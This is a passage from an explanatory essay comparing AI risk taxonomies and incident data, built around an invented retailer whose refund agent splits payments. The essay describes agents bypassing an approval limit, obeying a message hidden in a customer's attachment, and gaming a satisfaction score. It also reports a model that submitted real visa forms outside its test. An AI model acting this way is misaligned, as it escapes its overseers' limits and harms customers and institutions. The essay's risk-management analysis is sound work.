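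The tool saves a company from reading nine documents, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list of risks. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the demonstration and positive informal feedback, but they don't report how often the tool misses a risk. If the chosen taxonomy has no category for an agent that bypasses its limits, the tool can't propose that risk from the taxonomy.

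The description also affects the result. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, ran the tool from the viewpoints of eight or nine people involved in each of three invented systems. They counted a conflict whenever a risk appeared for one person but not for another:

| System | Risks found | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection that blocks payments | 30 | 20 (about two-thirds) |
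| Self-driving vehicle | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical assistant that decides who needs surgery | 47 | 10 (21%) |

A language model supplied the viewpoints, so no real surgeons or bank customers took part. Yadav and colleagues also reworded each description in six ways and kept a risk only if it appeared for every wording that produced any risks, so a change of spelling could create a "conflict". The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much real people disagree. But they are a good reason for the retailer to run such a tool more than once, describing its refund agent from the customer's side as well as its own.

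### Sorting 133 real incidents

Comparing taxonomies can't reveal a risk that all of them miss, which is why some researchers start from incidents instead. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, proposes nine domains with 53 more specific threats. The domains are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler then sorted 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or failed. Every incident fitted a domain:

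| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains | 9 | 7% |

None of the nine domains is named for loss of control, and none of the 53 threats describes an agent that exceeds its authority without instructions. Huwyler publishes totals for the largest domains but not how each incident was classified, so readers can't tell whether the 133 incidents included such a case or where it was counted. Going by the definitions, it would most likely fall under "unreliable outputs", which covers illogical or false results without outside manipulation. But an agent that splits a payment to avoid an approval step has taken an effective action that it wasn't supposed to take, rather than produced a false result.

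Full coverage is easier to achieve and less informative when categories are broad, especially if the same person designs the categories and sorts the incidents. A taxonomy with the single category "something went wrong with AI" would also classify all 133 incidents. The sample may also contain few examples of a new kind of failure. If 1% of all incidents involved agents acting without instructions, a random sample of 133 would have about a 26% chance of containing none.

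A more informative test would check whether people working separately put the same incident in the same category, and whether incidents in one category need similar safeguards. Huwyler's paper reports neither check. It also describes its data inconsistently. According to the methods section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025 and were mostly unreliable outputs and biases, but the results section gives the dates and totals above.

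The high share of misuse is probably accurate for reported incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the same database by the MIT taxonomy. An earlier version attributed 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors. Across all years the share was 35%, or 426 incidents, and 329 of those were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A language model did the sorting, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* calls this work a proof of concept.

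But reported incidents are a biased sample of what goes wrong. The victim of a deepfake scam may talk to a journalist. If the retailer's staff find that an agent has split a refund, they will probably fix the problem and tell nobody outside the company.

### What developers and researchers expect

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared recorded harms with the risks that people had written down in advance. For developers' views, they used model cards, the short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Very few were informative:

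| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
| Cards with actual information in that section | 9,668 |
| Mentions of risks on those cards | 37,401 |
| Different risks after removing repeats | 2,863 |

Only about 2% of the cards described any risk. Most of the other risk sections still contained the template's text. The share of cards with a risk section also fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, perhaps because more developers were adapting existing models and copying their documents.

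Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 mentions with 967 risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents recorded by January 2025:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; AI system safety and failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
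| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about faults in the model, such as bias and errors, which account for about half of the recorded harms. They say little about what criminals might do with the model. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use too, but the gap is small, at 17% of research against 22% of incidents. Researchers focus much more on social and economic harm than the incidents would suggest. Rao and colleagues defend this focus as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom appear in the news as single events.

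The developers' percentages partly reflect how often warnings were copied, because Rao and colleagues counted repeated mentions. If many people copied a warning from one popular model, each copy was counted.

Rao and colleagues also tested the categories by having a language model sort the risks in the MIT repository into its seven domains. The model's answers matched the repository's for 83% of the risks, and many of the disagreements were reasonable. For example, one risk described somebody using an ideal system for a purpose its creators didn't intend. The repository places this under system failures, and the language model placed it under malicious use. If about one risk in six can change domain depending on who sorts it, small differences between the columns mean little.

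"AI pursuing its own goals" makes up less than 1% of both the developers' risks and the recorded incidents. These low shares are weak evidence that the risk is small today, because the data end in January 2025, before many companies had given agents the power to act and long before the escapes of summer 2026.

### One refund and three causes

A single invented case shows what the categories can and can't do. The retailer now lets its agent refund up to $200 without approval. At the end of the month, the accounts show five refunds of $180, or $900 in total. This could have happened in at least three ways:

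- Nobody instructed it. A customer asked for $900, and the agent split the payment to avoid waiting for a manager.
- A customer hid a message in an attachment, telling the agent to split the payment.
- The agent broke no limit. It paid $180 each to five customers who kept complaining but were owed nothing, because the retailer scores it on customer satisfaction. Quieter customers with better claims got nothing.

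| | Uninstructed | Hidden message | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, undated list | Control: "rogue" AI | Security: adversarial attack | Ethical: values misalignment |
| NIST AI 600-1 | No clear heading | Information security | Harmful bias, if some groups lose out |
| MIT, by cause | AI system, intentional, after deployment | Person, intentional, after deployment | AI system, intentional, after deployment |
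| MIT, by hazard | AI pursuing its own goals | Security attacks; fraud | AI pursuing its own goals; perhaps discrimination |
| US control incident? | Yes, if significant | No; a cybersecurity incident | Probably not |
| Owner | Manager accountable for the agent | Head of security | Head of customer service, who chose the score |
| First remedy | Suspend the agent's power to refund; look for other limits it has got round | Stop the payment; check what else the agent reads from customers | Change the score; review refused claims |

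PwC's short list works well here because it puts each of the three causes under its own heading, and each heading leads to a sensible owner. The MIT taxonomy is far more detailed, but it gives the uninstructed case and the satisfaction case the same cause and much the same hazard, although the first calls for tighter permissions and the second for a better measure. But PwC's headings help only after somebody has found the cause. An employee who sees five payments in the accounts would probably write "refund errors" under "performance".

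No category in NIST's generative AI profile fits the uninstructed case well. Staff might choose "human-AI configuration", but that category is about how people use AI, so the retailer could end up retraining employees who did nothing wrong. In May, NIST's *AI Incident Response* proposed a simpler division between attacks on AI and harms from its misuse or malfunction. The uninstructed case and the satisfaction case both fall in the second group, so this division doesn't separate their causes either.

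The control-incident definition separates the causes best, but it leaves some room for argument. NIST, NSA and CISA list an unauthorised payment as an example, but it is less clear whether $900 makes it "significant", because the agencies have left severity scores for future work. Twenty such cases would be easier to classify. The satisfaction case is probably not a control incident, since the agent stayed within its limit and pursued the score it was given. But the definition also covers implicit policies, and someone could argue that "pay people what they are owed" is one.

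### Finding out which cause it was

The retailer can rule out some causes quickly. If five different customers received the money, nobody split a refund. If one customer received all of it, staff should search everything the agent read for hidden instructions.

Finding such a message doesn't prove that it caused the split. The retailer can copy the agent into a test system with fake payments and run the same request 50 times with the hidden text and 50 times without it. If the agent splits the refund 48 times with the text and never without it, the text is almost certainly the cause. If it does so 45 times with the text and 44 times without it, the customer attempted an attack, but the agent would probably have split the refund anyway.

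Staff should also check their own instructions for ambiguity. "You may issue refunds of up to $200" could mean $200 per payment. If the agent stops splitting refunds once the instruction says "$200 in total per order", the problem was mostly a badly written limit, which belongs under performance. If the agent keeps splitting them, it is getting round a clearly stated limit. These tests are more convincing when the agent misbehaves, because it might behave better in a test than at work.

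Finding the problem in the satisfaction case requires comparing customers with equally good claims. Suppose that, among customers who are owed a refund, the agent pays 95% of those who write four times but only 60% of those who write once. Checking whether each payment was under $200 would not reveal this difference.

An attack may not be the most likely cause. TechTarget quotes a forecast by Gartner analyst Craig Porter that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of company policy, not malicious attacks. But Porter's figure covers both agents that behave badly and employees who share too much information, so it doesn't show how often agents will behave badly without being instructed to.

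### Why $14,000 is a misleading score

Suppose the agent splits 20 refunds of $900 in a month, and a manager would have refused everything above $200. The loss is:

20 × ($900 − $200) = $14,000

On the retailer's grid, this scores 5 for likelihood, the highest possible, and 2 for impact. Multiplying them gives 10 out of 25, the same score as a chatbot that misquotes delivery dates. Counting a full year's loss of $168,000 raises the score only to 15, so the retailer might decide to wait until next quarter to fix the problem.

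The score measures what the behaviour cost in a setting where the agent could spend little. The uninstructed case matters because it shows that the agent gets round an approval step that is in its way. If the retailer used the same agent to pay suppliers, with a $25,000 limit, paying one $100,000 invoice in four parts would put $75,000 past the approver, more than five months' worth of split refunds. The hidden-message case matters because it shows that the agent obeys text from customers, and the next message might ask for other customers' addresses instead of money.

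In the satisfaction case, nothing exceeds the limit, so the same formula gives a loss of zero. If 100 quiet customers a month each go without $140 they are owed, they lose $14,000 a month in total, but the retailer keeps that money and its register shows no loss.

An obvious repair is to cap the total refund for each order in the payment software. This would prevent the split refunds whether or not an attacker had instructed the agent, and the exposure in the register would fall to almost nothing. The risk's owner could then close the entry. But if nobody had instructed the agent, it would still be inclined to get round limits, and it might have other permissions without a cap. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations set criteria for incidents and near-misses in advance, and that they verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. For example, the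 retailer could require staff to report any uninstructed bypass of a limit to a senior manager on the same day, whatever the amount, and to check the agent's other permissions before anyone closes the entry.

A real incident in 2026 caused an even smaller direct loss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

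The US government treated this incident as serious, though a risk register that scored only damage would have ranked it lowest. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that Anthropic told the State Department in October, and that by the next day the White House's AI task force was requiring developers to disclose and remedy such incidents. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply.
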